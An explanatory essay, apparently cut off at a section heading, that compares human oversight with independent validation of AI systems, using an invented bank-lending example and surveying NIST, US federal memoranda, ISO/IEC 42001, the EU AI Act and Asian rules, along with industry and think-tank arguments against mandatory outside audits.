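# Should AI risk-management standards require independent validation as well as human oversight?

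## What human oversight and independent validation each do

Human oversight and independent validation are two ways of limiting the harm that artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do. Human oversight means that people can understand, monitor, correct or stop a system while it is in use. Validation means gathering evidence that a system works for its intended use, under the conditions in which people will use it. Validation is independent when the people doing it did not build the system and its builders do not control their pay, reporting line or methods. Governments and standards bodies publish AI risk-management standards, which set out how an organisation should find, measure and reduce such harm. Most of these standards call for human oversight, but fewer call for independent validation, and regulators, companies and researchers disagree about whether more should.

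An invented example helps show the difference. A bank receives 100,000 loan applications a year and has bought an AI system that recommends approving or refusing each one. Twenty loan officers review the recommendations, about 5,000 each a year, and make the final decisions. The software company that built the system is its developer, and the bank that uses it is the deployer.

The officers provide human oversight by acting on the system's outputs one at a time, before a decision reaches the applicant. To validate the system, someone would run several thousand past applications through it before launch and compare its recommendations with what those borrowers went on to do. They would repeat this at intervals, because applicants and the economy change and a model's accuracy can drift.

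### One odd file and one small bias

Suppose a deckhand on a fishing boat earns a year's income between May and August and applies for a loan. The developer built the lending system mostly from the records of people with monthly salaries, so it treats the eight months without income as unemployment and recommends refusal. A loan officer who opens the bank statements can see that the money arrives every summer and can approve the loan. A validator would probably miss the mistake, because one wrong answer in 100,000 changes the error rate by only a thousandth of a percentage point. The summary figures wouldn't show the problem unless the validator thought to test seasonal workers as a group.

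Now suppose that 20,000 of the applications come from members of an ethnic minority and 80,000 from everyone else, and that the two groups have equally good finances. The system recommends approval for 60% of the majority and 57% of the minority, so 600 people a year miss out on a favourable recommendation. Each refusal looks ordinary on its own, since the application was near the line and the stated reason is plausible. In a month, one officer handles roughly 80 files from the minority and 330 from the rest. With so few files, chance alone typically moves the difference between the two approval rates by about six percentage points, twice the size of the bias. Even if the officer kept a tally for a full year, chance would produce a gap of three points or more about one year in twelve. Across all 100,000 files, though, the gap is nearly eight times its standard error (the typical size of chance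 variation), so chance is not a plausible explanation.

*Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage*, by the legal scholars Kim and Eisler (2026), describes the same procedure for finding discrimination by an algorithm: run the algorithm on a population, split the results by race and apply a standard significance test. Kim and Eisler point out that the people affected cannot do this themselves because they lack the data. One of their examples is research on US home loans, in which Latino and Black borrowers paid interest rates about 0.05 to 0.08 percentage points higher. On a $300,000 loan, that is about $150 to $240 a year, a difference no borrower could detect from their own paperwork.

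A validator can measure such a gap whether or not it is unlawful, which depends on where the bank operates. In the United States, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed all reference to "disparate impact" from its main credit-discrimination rule, effective 21 July 2026, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026). Under that doctrine, a neutral-looking practice can break the law through its unequal results. Two civil-society groups challenged the amendments in court on 29 October, according to Rouzer (2026) in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*.

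The line between the two controls is less clear in the research literature than in the bank. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides human oversight into layers. In the real-time layer, someone corrects single outputs. In the "systemic" layer, people watch aggregate data, such as measures of group fairness, over days or weeks. On that wide definition, a bank analyst who tallies approvals by ethnicity is a human overseer too. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, takes a narrower view. It concentrates on oversight during use, because that is when a person can still step in before an output takes effect. The narrower sense is more useful here, because if "human oversight" covers every human activity that reduces risk, a standard that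 requires it already requires validation.

EDPS also warns that an organisation that counts on its staff to catch mistakes may put less effort into testing the system before release. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) describes the research results on how well people catch such mistakes as mixed.

### Approving, monitoring and being accountable

People use "human oversight" for at least three arrangements, and a bank could adopt any of them without the others. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) gives the usual names. A human *in the loop* takes an active part in the decisions, as the twenty loan officers do. A human *on the loop* monitors a system that acts by itself and intervenes when something looks wrong. For example, the bank could let the system approve loans automatically while one supervisor watches a dashboard and can switch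 the system off. With a human *in command*, people keep ultimate authority over the system and its objectives, and someone is accountable for the results. At the bank, that might be the head of lending, who may never review an individual application.

A person can be accountable for a system's output without being able to catch its errors. The research programme AlgoSoc lists the roles that people expect a human in the loop to play, and it separates "being the accountable party" from detecting and correcting errors. Another role on the list is to signal, merely by being present, that some regulatory work has taken place. Gaube and colleagues warn about designs that make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it. EDPS, building on the work of Sterz and colleagues, names four conditions for effective oversight: a way to intervene, the information needed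 to judge the output, real authority to override it, and intentions that fit the role. A loan officer whose bonus depends on the number of files closed per day may well not meet the last condition.

### Verification, validation, testing and audit

Engineers distinguished verification from validation long before the current wave of AI. Verification means checking that a system meets a stated specification, while validation means checking that it is right for its use. NASA's *IV&V Overview* expresses the two as the questions "Are we building the product right?" and "Are we building the right product?"

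The bank's specification might state that the system must never use an applicant's postcode, must calculate the debt-to-income ratio by a set formula and must attach a reason to every refusal. An engineer can verify all of that in an afternoon or two. The system could meet the specification and still be useless, for instance because the specification rests on lending data from a boom in which nearly everyone repaid. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers covers this kind of failure in its standard for verification and validation, IEEE 1012. Under the 2004 edition, validation includes checking whether software solves the right problem and uses "the proper system assumptions" (IEEE, 2005).

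Testing serves both purposes. A tester runs the system on chosen inputs and compares its outputs with the correct ones. Validators also use analysis, inspection and review. Their choice of test matters a good deal. At a workshop reported in the US National Academies' *Evaluation, Testing, and Oversight* (2025), Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face argued for evaluation broken down by the groups a system affects. Otherwise, a validator could test all 100,000 loan files and report only an overall accuracy of, say, 91%, which wouldn't show whether the system is less accurate for some groups.

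An audit is a structured examination of a system or organisation against stated criteria, ending in a reported conclusion. It does not have to include validation. An auditor could confirm that the bank keeps records of every override and trains its officers every year without ever running the model. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, proposed a broader scope in *Independent Evaluations* (2024). Its list for an AI audit starts with whether the system is fit for purpose in its intended, likely or actual setting, then covers data quality, monitoring and documentation. NTIA added that audits need criteria for the examination and the auditor, and that where no agreed standard exists, readers need to know the scope and method to compare audits.

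### Degrees of independence

The same IEEE standard contains a widely used account of what makes a validator independent. IEEE broke independence into three parts.

Technical independence means that the validators took no part in the development, form their own understanding of the problem, and either use their own test tools or check any shared tools for faults first. A validator who borrows test data that assumes monthly salaries will miss people paid on other schedules, such as the deckhand, just as the developer did. Managerial independence means that a separate organisation chooses what to test, how and when, and can report its findings without the developer's prior approval. Financial independence means that someone outside the development organisation controls the budget, so that nobody can undermine the validation by diverting its funds. In a 1993 assessment of Space Shuttle software,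 the National Academies observed that tight deadlines and budgets can lead managers to cut independent checks when they should be expanding them.

IEEE then graded five common arrangements by how much of each part they preserve:

| Form | Who does the work | Technical | Managerial | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | A separate organisation | Rigorous | Rigorous | Rigorous |
| Modified | Separate staff who report to the lead contractor | Rigorous | Conditional | Rigorous |
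| Integrated | A separate organisation working side by side with the developers | Conditional | Rigorous | Rigorous |
| Internal | The developer's own staff, preferably from outside the project | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
| Embedded | The developer's own staff, working alongside the project team | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |

The last label can be confusing because in current AI policy an "embedded assessor" is an outside evaluator with access similar to an employee's, which is closer to what IEEE called integrated. IEEE has revised the standard three times since 2004, most recently in August 2025 (IEEE, 2025), but NASA still divides independence into the same three parts.

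Validation arrangements often meet one condition for independence but leave another in doubt. Virginia Tech's *Independent Verification & Validation (IV&V)* policy, for example, requires every very high-risk, complex IT project to use a third party from outside the development organisation. But the development organisation must pay for this out of the project budget, so the third party may not be financially independent.

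For the loan system, validators range from the software company's engineers testing their own product, through a separate validation team inside the bank, to an outside firm and finally a public authority such as the bank's supervisor. The bank's team did not build the system and has no obligations to the developer, so it scores well on IEEE's scale, which measures independence from the developer. But it works for an organisation that profits from cheap, fast lending decisions. It is also not a third party, because that term covers only bodies that are neither the developer nor the buyer or user.

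NTIA noted that insiders have better access to the relevant material than outside validators do, and in 2024 it judged internal evaluation to be the more mature practice. It still concluded that self-assessment was unlikely to be enough, partly because organisations may judge themselves more leniently than an outsider would.

### When a standard is binding

How binding a requirement is depends on the kind of document that contains it. A framework sets out aims and suggested practices that an organisation may choose to follow. A technical standard is more exact, and an assessor can check conformity with it, but it is not law either. IEEE describes the use of its standards as "wholly voluntary", and the word "shall" in IEEE 1012 marks what an organisation must do if it chooses to claim conformance. In supervisory guidance, a regulator explains how it interprets its own rules and what it will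 accept as compliance. An organisation can usually take another approach, but it then has to persuade the regulator. A law, such as New York City's requirement of bias audits for automated hiring tools, binds everyone within its scope and carries penalties.

A voluntary standard can carry more weight once a regulator endorses it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear power plants, first endorsed the 1986 edition of IEEE 1012 as "a method acceptable" for complying with parts of its rules on safety software. It later endorsed the 2004 edition, with clarifications and exceptions, in *Verification, Validation, Reviews, and Audits for Digital Computer Software*. Plant operators can still use another method, but they would have to make the case for it from scratch.

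Legislators can also write a standard into a statute, and a buyer can write it into a contract. If the bank's purchase agreement requires conformity with IEEE 1012, a developer that skips the work is in breach. A government department can refuse to consider bids from suppliers who do not conform, which has much the same effect as a law on a company that depends on public contracts. An organisation can also bind itself to a standard, as Virginia Tech did.

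Whether standards should require independent validation can't be answered without specifying which systems the requirement would cover. IEEE sorts software into four levels by how bad an error would be and how likely it is, and links the top level to classical independence and the next to the modified form. Choosing a level takes judgement. In IEEE's illustrative scheme, a frequent error that causes "some financial or social loss" belongs on level 3, and one that causes "major" loss on level 4. One wrongly refused loan looks like "some" loss, but 600 a year from the same cause could count as "major" loss.

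It also leaves open who would do the validating and what would follow from a bad result. The bank might only have to file the report, its board might have to respond in writing, or the bank might have to keep the system switched off until someone fixes the fault. People who favour "independent validation" may therefore mean anything from an internal memo to a licence to operate. The precise question is which systems a standard should require validation for, who should do it, and what should happen when a system fails.

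## What national standards and frameworks now require

Nearly all of the main AI standards and frameworks call for some form of testing as well as human oversight. Most of those that mention independence accept a colleague who did not build the system as independent. The main exceptions are in the European Union, where outside assessors must check some biometric systems and regulated products, and a voluntary code calls for outside evaluation of the most capable general-purpose models.

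### The NIST framework

The best-known US framework is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023) from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. It is voluntary and covers organisations of any size in any sector. It has four functions: Govern (set policies and responsibilities), Map (work out the system's context and risks), Measure (test and monitor) and Manage (decide what to do about the risks). Under each function, NIST lists outcomes for organisations to reach by whatever methods they choose.

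Three outcomes in NIST's framework, *AI RMF 1.0*, concern human oversight. Under Govern 3.2, an organisation has policies that set out who works with an AI system and who oversees it. Under Map 2.2, it documents the limits of the system's knowledge and how people may use and oversee the output. Under Map 3.5, it defines, assesses and documents its oversight processes. The bank with twenty loan officers would therefore need to appoint the officers and also assess whether their reviews work. But NIST does not set a level of performance, such as the share of bad recommendations the officers should catch.

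The outcomes on testing are more detailed. NIST calls for tests before deployment and regularly during use. Under Measure 2.3, the organisation demonstrates the system's performance in conditions similar to actual use. Under Measure 2.5, it shows that the system is "valid and reliable" and documents how far the results hold outside the conditions in which the system was developed. Measure 2.11 adds an evaluation of fairness and bias. Together these amount to validation. A bank that followed them would test the lending system on applicants like its own rather than rely on the developer's results from another lender.

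Measure 1.3 calls for regular assessments that involve "internal experts who did not serve as front-line developers", independent assessors, or both. An organisation can therefore use only its own staff. The experts only have to be "involved", so the developers could still lead the assessment. The measure also sets no conditions on pay or reporting line, so an engineer from a neighbouring team who answers to the same manager would qualify. That is about the level of independence that IEEE called internal.

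NIST notes in its introduction to the Measure function that independent review can make testing more effective and reduce internal bias and conflicts of interest, but the numbered outcomes don't require outside review. Organisations consult users, outside experts and affected communities only "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance", and each organisation sets its own tolerance.

A companion Playbook suggests ways to reach the outcomes. In the Govern section, NIST suggests that policies describe how the organisation tests and validates its models and how often it audits them. The section also cites IEEE 1012's risk levels, which link higher risk to stricter independence.

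NIST is revising the framework. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. One of the human-oversight outcomes, Govern 3.2, is under a heading about workforce diversity, equity and inclusion, so NIST would have to rename the heading or move the item. On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor for public comment, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0. "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", which replaced "artificial intelligence" in federal usage under an executive order described in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). NIST's illustration for the draft shows the same four functions as version 1.0, which remains the current final version while NIST collects comments.

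### Independent evaluation in US federal agencies

Federal agencies must follow stricter rules than private companies when they use AI. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies are run, has issued two sets of these rules, and the second weakened the part on independent evaluation.

The first set was the Office of Management and Budget's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a March 2024 memorandum known as M-24-10. It covered AI that could affect people's rights or safety. Its minimum practices listed "Independently evaluate the AI" separately from an impact assessment and a test in real-world conditions. An agency's chief AI officer, its AI oversight board or an office with testing duties had to review the documents, including the test results, and make sure that the system worked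 as intended and that its benefits outweighed its risks. The reviewers could not have been directly involved in developing the system. The agency also had to build this evaluation into its process for clearing systems for release.

After launch, an agency had to test the system again in real-world conditions at least once a year and after any significant change. An internal authority not directly involved in developing or operating the system had to oversee that review.

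OMB replaced M-24-10 on 3 April 2025 with M-25-21, the Executive Office of the President's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). The minimum practices in M-24-10 had applied for about four months, since 1 December 2024.

M-25-21 keeps independent review as one of seven items in the impact assessment. A reviewer inside the agency who took no part in development reads the assessment and identifies "any potential concerns or gaps". The agency adds the comments to the file and shows them to the official who accepts the risk, who can sign despite any concerns. The reviewer no longer has to establish that the system works. M-25-21 also replaces the yearly review by an uninvolved authority with testing and "periodic human review" where feasible, with no set interval.

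Suppose a federal agency bought the invented lending system to screen applicants for government-backed loans. Under M-24-10, the agency would have had to check whether the system performed significantly worse for some demographic groups, and a separate office would have had to review the results before release. Under M-25-21, the agency must still test the system before deployment and assess its possible effects on civil rights, but the minimum practices no longer specifically require it to compare performance across groups. The agency might do so anyway, and an alert reviewer might ask for it.

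Removing the phrase "independently evaluate" changed the rule less than it appears to, because both memoranda allow the agency to use its own staff and neither requires the reviewer to run the system. Under both, the independent reviewer mostly examines other people's tests.

The vendor can even run those tests itself. When an agency lacks access to the code, model or data, both memoranda allow it to send evaluation data to the vendor and get results back. The vendor could then train its system on that data, which would inflate the results. M-25-21's procurement recommendations encourage agencies to check for this but don't require it.

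The change weakened the human oversight requirements less. M-25-21 requires oversight, intervention and accountability "suitable for high-impact use cases", training for operators, and a timely human review for people who appeal, when appropriate. OMB dropped the earlier memorandum's instruction to train operators to combat automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one should question it, and now refers only to managing "associated risks".

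The new rules apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. The areas listed include credit, employment, housing and health. A use can count as high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision, but "principal basis" is open to interpretation. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, the government's HR agency, advised that AI uses that support the evaluation of job applicants probably aren't high-impact. On that reading, a hiring tool could influence thousands of applications without being subject to the minimum practices, because a person makes the decision.

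Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they followed the minimum practices, and they must safely stop using any high-impact system that does not comply. Limited pilots are exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them. The officer can also waive a requirement in writing if it would increase overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year, and the agency must publish a summary. The memorandum does not cover national security systems, and intelligence agencies are exempt from the minimum practices.

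The news outlet FedScoop asked 28 agencies about the deadline. Some had met it, others had reclassified systems or still had work to finish, and a few appeared to have missed it entirely. Reclassification can be legitimate, since an agency may have put a system in the wrong category at first, but it also removes the testing and review duties without anyone fixing the system.

Bank supervisors work from separate guidance. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, has a framework for examiners with one part on human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop controls and another on internal audit and "independent challenge" (OCC, 2026). The framework uses the new term "Super Intelligence" throughout.

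### What an ISO certificate covers

Companies that want outside recognition for their AI practices often turn to ISO/IEC 42001, which the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission published in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments, records and internal reviews through which an organisation runs its AI work. An annex lists controls, including one on the verification and validation of AI systems. An organisation compares its own controls with this list and justifies any it leaves out. The accompanying guidance also covers human reviewers with authority to override a system's output.

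An outside auditor who certifies an organisation under ISO/IEC 42001 confirms that it has such a management system and follows it, not that any particular product is accurate or safe. If the company behind the lending system were certified, an auditor would have checked that it sets criteria for validation and keeps the results, but would not have had to run any loan applications through the system. The three-point gap between the two groups of applicants could persist at a certified company that followed its own procedures and judged the gap acceptable.

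ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, covers the certifiers. It adds AI-specific requirements, including on auditors' competence and how long an audit should take, to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. The general standard already bars certifiers from offering consultancy on management systems, so they should not end up auditing their own advice. Together the two standards, both voluntary, make the certifier more independent and better qualified, but they do not widen what it examines.

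### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is a law that requires both human oversight and testing for systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, interpret their output, override them and stop them. Developers must also enable those people to stay aware of automation bias, the detail that OMB dropped. For some systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

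Testing comes under Article 9, on risk management. Developers must test a high-risk system before they put it on the market, against metrics and thresholds that they defined in advance and that suit its purpose. The article does not specify who carries out the tests. That leaves the question of independence to Article 43, on conformity assessment, the procedure that shows a product meets the law. The answer depends on the type of system:

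- For most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, the developer assesses its own system. These include education, hiring, credit scoring, public benefits, law enforcement, migration and the courts.
- For biometric systems, the developer may assess its own system only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications that cover the requirements. Otherwise it needs a notified body, an outside assessor that a member state has designated for the job.
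- For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices and lifts, the developer follows the procedure in those rules. Many medical devices need a notified body on that basis.

The lending system would fall into the first group. Its developer could examine its own documentation, declare that the system complies and sell it across the EU without an outside test. The European Commission can extend assessment by notified bodies to that group, so a stricter rule might not require a new law.

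A notified body examines the system's technical documentation as well as the developer's quality management, and can obtain the training and test data where it needs them. If it is not satisfied with the developer's tests, it must carry out adequate tests itself. Few of the other instruments described here give an outside assessor that duty.

Harmonised standards are European technical standards written at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has published a standard's reference, a developer that follows it is presumed to meet the matching legal requirements. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed their original deadline of April 2025. The first draft to reach public enquiry, prEN 18286 on quality management, did so only in October 2025. Until suitable standards exist, developers of biometric systems must have them assessed by a notified body. Once the standards arrive,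 developers who apply them in full can choose to assess their own systems instead, so finishing the standards could reduce outside assessment.

The lack of standards was also a main reason for postponing the high-risk rules. Amendments in 2026 moved the start date for the listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Developers that break the rules once they apply can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

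### Outside evaluation of the most capable models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers of these models must evaluate them and reduce the risks. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to do so.

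The code's safety and security chapter commits signatories to having qualified independent external evaluators test these models, in addition to running their own tests. This is the clearest call for independent validation among these instruments, but it has two exceptions. A company can skip outside evaluation if it shows that the model is similarly safe to one that has already gone through the process. It can also do without an outside evaluator if it searched early enough, including through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody suitable. The second exception could matter a good deal if qualified evaluators are scarce.

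Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined in July 2025. The legal duties behind the code apply to every company they cover, so a company that does not sign must show by other means that it complies. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since August 2026.

### The United Kingdom and Asia

The United Kingdom's AI Risk Management Toolkit of September 2026 includes testing by people independent of the project team. An organisation could use its own staff for this, as it could under Measure 1.3 or the US memorandum M-25-21. Under the toolkit, however, the independent people do the testing itself, whereas under M-25-21 they review the paperwork.

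Singapore's AI Verify is a voluntary testing framework with software that companies can run on their own systems. It combines technical tests, such as those for fairness and robustness, with checks on a company's processes, including human oversight. It sets no pass mark. Singapore has also run a pilot that paired companies using generative AI with specialist testing firms, but it did not make outside testing compulsory.

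South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires human supervision and a risk-management plan for "high-impact" AI, a category that includes loan screening and hiring. Its rules on independent checks are weaker, as companies must only try to obtain verification and certification before they offer a high-impact system. To create demand for these checks, the law requires public bodies to give preference to products that have them when buying AI. Fines are low, at no more than 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government announced that it would not impose them for at least a year.

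China requires a security assessment before a company releases a generative AI service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, but lets the company choose whether to do the assessment itself or hire a third party. The company then files the results with the authorities. Under TC260-003, a technical document from 2024, assessors draw at least 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 or more, and people check the answers, at least 90% of which must be acceptable. Much of the test concerns political and other prohibited content, so a high score would be little evidence that a lending system treats seasonal workers fairly.

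The table compares the main instruments on oversight, testing, the choice of tester and legal force.

| Instrument | Human oversight | Testing | Who may test or assess | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI RMF 1.0 | Defined, assessed and documented | Before and during use | Own staff; non-developers or outside assessors take part | Voluntary |
| OMB M-25-21 | Required for high-impact AI | Before and during use | Agency or vendor; an uninvolved colleague reviews the impact assessment | Binding on US agencies, with waivers |
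| ISO/IEC 42001 | Covered in guidance | Validation is a listed control | The organisation; an outside certifier audits its management system | Voluntary |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Required by design and in use | Before sale | Developer for most listed uses; notified body for some biometrics and products | Law, from December 2027 |
| EU General-Purpose AI Code | Not its main subject | Model evaluations | Developer and outside evaluators, with two exceptions | Voluntary route to meeting legal duties |
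| Singapore's AI Verify | Process checks | Technical tests, no pass mark | The company itself or an outside tester | Voluntary |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Required for high-impact AI | Effort to obtain verification before launch | Verification and certification bodies | Law, with low fines |
| China's security assessment | Staff monitor content | Before release, with a pass mark | The company itself or a third party | Compulsory for covered services |

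## The view that human oversight and the developer's own testing are enough

Opponents of a general requirement for independent validation generally argue that the companies that build and use an AI system should test it themselves, that people should stay in charge of it, and that the law should hold those companies responsible for what happens. In the case of the invented bank, the software company would test the lending system, the bank would try it on its own applicants, the twenty loan officers would review its recommendations, and nobody else would have to approve it.

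### Who holds the view, and how far each goes

The Business Software Alliance (BSA), whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce, opposes even some voluntary schemes for independent validation. In August 2026 it wrote against California's SB 813, under which the state would register independent verification organisations (IVOs), outside bodies that check AI systems against set safety or risk criteria (BSA, 2026). No company would have to hire an IVO, but BSA still called the scheme "premature". It does support legally requiring companies that develop or deploy high-risk AI to carry out impact assessments and run risk-management programmes, for which it recommends the NIST framework.

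Two other trade associations object mainly to the timing of audit requirements. CCIA and SIIA (2026), which represent internet and software companies, opposed a Massachusetts bill that would make the largest AI developers hire an independent auditor every year. They warned of "process for process's sake" and asked the state to first find out whether qualified auditors and usable standards exist, as a new Virginia law directs a state department to do. In similar testimony for the trade association NetChoice, *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, Bos (2026) called an audit against undefined terms "theater" and asked legislators to remove the audit clause or study its feasibility. None of these groups argues that outside audits could never work.

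Think tanks are more divided. In *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, Daniel Lyons (2026) of the American Enterprise Institute opposes mandatory government vetting and predicts that it would do little for security while harming innovation and competition. He is objecting to government approval of models, which is a stricter rule than testing by an outside firm. At the libertarian Cato Institute, the policy analyst Londono warns against "rigid rules that could smother a fast-moving technology". But Cato's review of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 2026 discussion draft in Congress, was fairly favourable to the draft's compulsory outside auditors. Cato thought that private auditors might stop a government from using unfounded safety claims to block a company the government disliked, though it worried that industry could capture the licensing system. The Cato Institute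 (2026) also criticised the White House's unpublished testing framework because it left outsiders with "no way to verify the process".

US officials have mostly objected to compulsory requirements. At a congressional hearing in January 2026, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios rejected "one-size-fits-all regulation" and wanted existing regulators to stay in charge of their own fields, according to IAPP's *How OSTP's Kratsios views future of US AI legislation, NIST's role*. Fortune's *Trump administration embraces AI oversight policies it once rejected* (2026) reports that by May the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had completed more than 40 evaluations of advanced models under voluntary agreements. The executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), invites developers to give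 the government up to 30 days' early access to certain models, but that section may not be read as authorizing mandatory licensing or preclearance. The White House Accord of September 2026, under which AI companies agreed to hire outside auditors, is also voluntary.

### Knowledge of the system and its setting

A developer knows which data it used, which faults it has already fixed and where the model tends to behave oddly. A deployer knows its customers and staff. An outside validator has to learn all of this and may misread a result that an insider would understand.

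NTIA gave this argument a good deal of weight in its 2024 accountability report, citing access and maturity. It quoted a comment from the law firm DLA Piper that building AI assessments into existing accountability structures "should likely be the default model". But NTIA judged self-assessments "unlikely to be sufficient". It observed that an internal evaluation's effect depends on how the company communicates the results internally and "how much management cares about them". It also pointed out that other fields had found independent evaluation necessary. IEEE told the agency that allowing developers to certify their own software is "a clear conflict of interest".

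Outsiders with access can learn much of what they initially lack. Under the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, auditors would see unredacted records and could question staff and examine systems. No single insider knows everything relevant either. The company that built the lending system has never met the deckhand, and the bank may never have seen the training data. Familiarity with the system can also lead the developer to miss a fault, since its tests may rely on the same assumption about monthly salaries as the system.

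A related argument is that forcing companies to publish internal assessments would make those assessments less thorough, because staff would be wary of recording problems. BSA made this argument to NTIA, which agreed that outside pressure could discourage rigorous self-examination. This is a reasonable objection to publication, but a validator can report to a regulator in confidence. The objection also depends on companies being frank in private, which outsiders cannot easily check. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, said in comments on an event about failures to contain AI agents that voluntary reports from AI companies "have proven insufficient". Arnold proposed mandatory incident reporting and powers to investigate, which would help after a failure but would not replace testing before one.

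### Rules that age faster than the technology

A standard that prescribes a particular test can soon become out of date. With China's content test, for example, developers can train a model to do well on a known type of question, and the test may be a poor measure of what the next generation of models can do. BSA similarly argues that if a state licenses auditors before their methods have matured, it may favour whichever methods are in use at the time.

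In late 2025 the Bank of England held three roundtables with banks and insurers. According to the Bank's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026), most participants saw no need yet for detailed AI-specific rules, but several said that their traditional approach to validating models would not last as generative AI spread. That approach relied on understanding how a model turns inputs into outputs, which is no longer practical for the most complex systems.

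The International Center for Law & Economics, a research centre that favours light regulation, bases its case for "strategic forbearance" on the option value of information. In economics, this is the benefit of delaying a hard-to-reverse decision until better evidence arrives. The argument is weaker for testing than for most kinds of regulation, because testing is one of the main ways to get that evidence. The centre also recommends that AI rules expire or be reviewed at set times, which would limit the damage from a bad rule.

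A legislature can also require testing without prescribing the method. Kevin Frazier, another Cato author, wants rules that keep pace with AI release cycles. His *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI* (2026) proposes competing private evaluators, each specialising in a risk such as cyberattacks or biological weapons and supervised by an agency that knows the field. The evaluators could update their tests continuously, and CAISI would set a minimum standard for all of them. Slower procedures, with appeals and court review, would apply mainly when someone wanted to block a model's release. Frazier recognises that companies might shop around for the easiest evaluator, which is why the scheme needs the common minimum.

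Similarly, several of the Bank of England's participants who doubted the old methods wanted more testing and monitoring of what whole AI systems do, and less effort spent on explaining their inner workings. A well-drafted requirement could specify this.

### Cost and delay

In NTIA's *Required Evaluations* (2024), the US Chamber of Commerce put the cost of an audit at "hundreds of thousands of dollars". The AI company Hugging Face listed the costs as technical, legal and standards experts, people who understand the setting, labelled data and computing power. Many of these costs are no lower for a smaller customer. If an audit costs $300,000, the invented bank pays $3 for each of its 100,000 applications, while a credit union with 2,000 applications pays $150 for each.

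Whether that burden falls on small firms depends on how legislators draft the requirement. Bos, CCIA and SIIA all cited startups, but the Illinois and Massachusetts bills they opposed apply the audit duty only to "large frontier developers", the biggest companies building the most capable general-purpose models. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act sets its threshold at $500 million in annual revenue and would require audits twice a year. Even at $900,000 each, two audits would cost less than 0.4% of such a company's annual revenue. Audits of the most advanced models could cost more than the Chamber's figure, which was for AI audits in general, but those companies are also far better able to pay.

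The objection is stronger against rules for everyday systems. *California AI bill could jumpstart audit industry, but big tech isn't happy* (Miller, 2025) reports that business groups said a California bill requiring third-party audits of automated-decision tools could slow or even stop the development of new ones. NTIA took up several of commenters' suggestions for cutting the cost. Auditors could reuse a company's internal assessments, ask a fixed set of questions without needing all the underlying data, and share the expense of developing standards. A credit union might also rely on a single validation of the product paid for by the developer, and test only how the product works on local applicants.

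The cost of delay is harder to estimate. Companies wanted a short wait even under the voluntary federal scheme. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that an earlier version of the June executive order provided for 90 days of early access, and that the White House postponed the signing after industry complained of overregulation.

A mandate could also cause delay because there are too few auditors. Miller found that only a handful of firms audited automated-decision tools in August 2025. Roll Call's *US agency calls for audits of AI systems to ensure accountability* (2024) reported a warning from Alan Davidson, then head of NTIA, that a working audit system could take years to build. But few people will train as auditors if nobody has to hire them, and a requirement with a distant start date would give them a reason to train.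 Illinois's bill set its first audits for 2028, which Bos considered unrealistic because the bill included no plan for developing the standards that auditors would use.

### Who answers for the result

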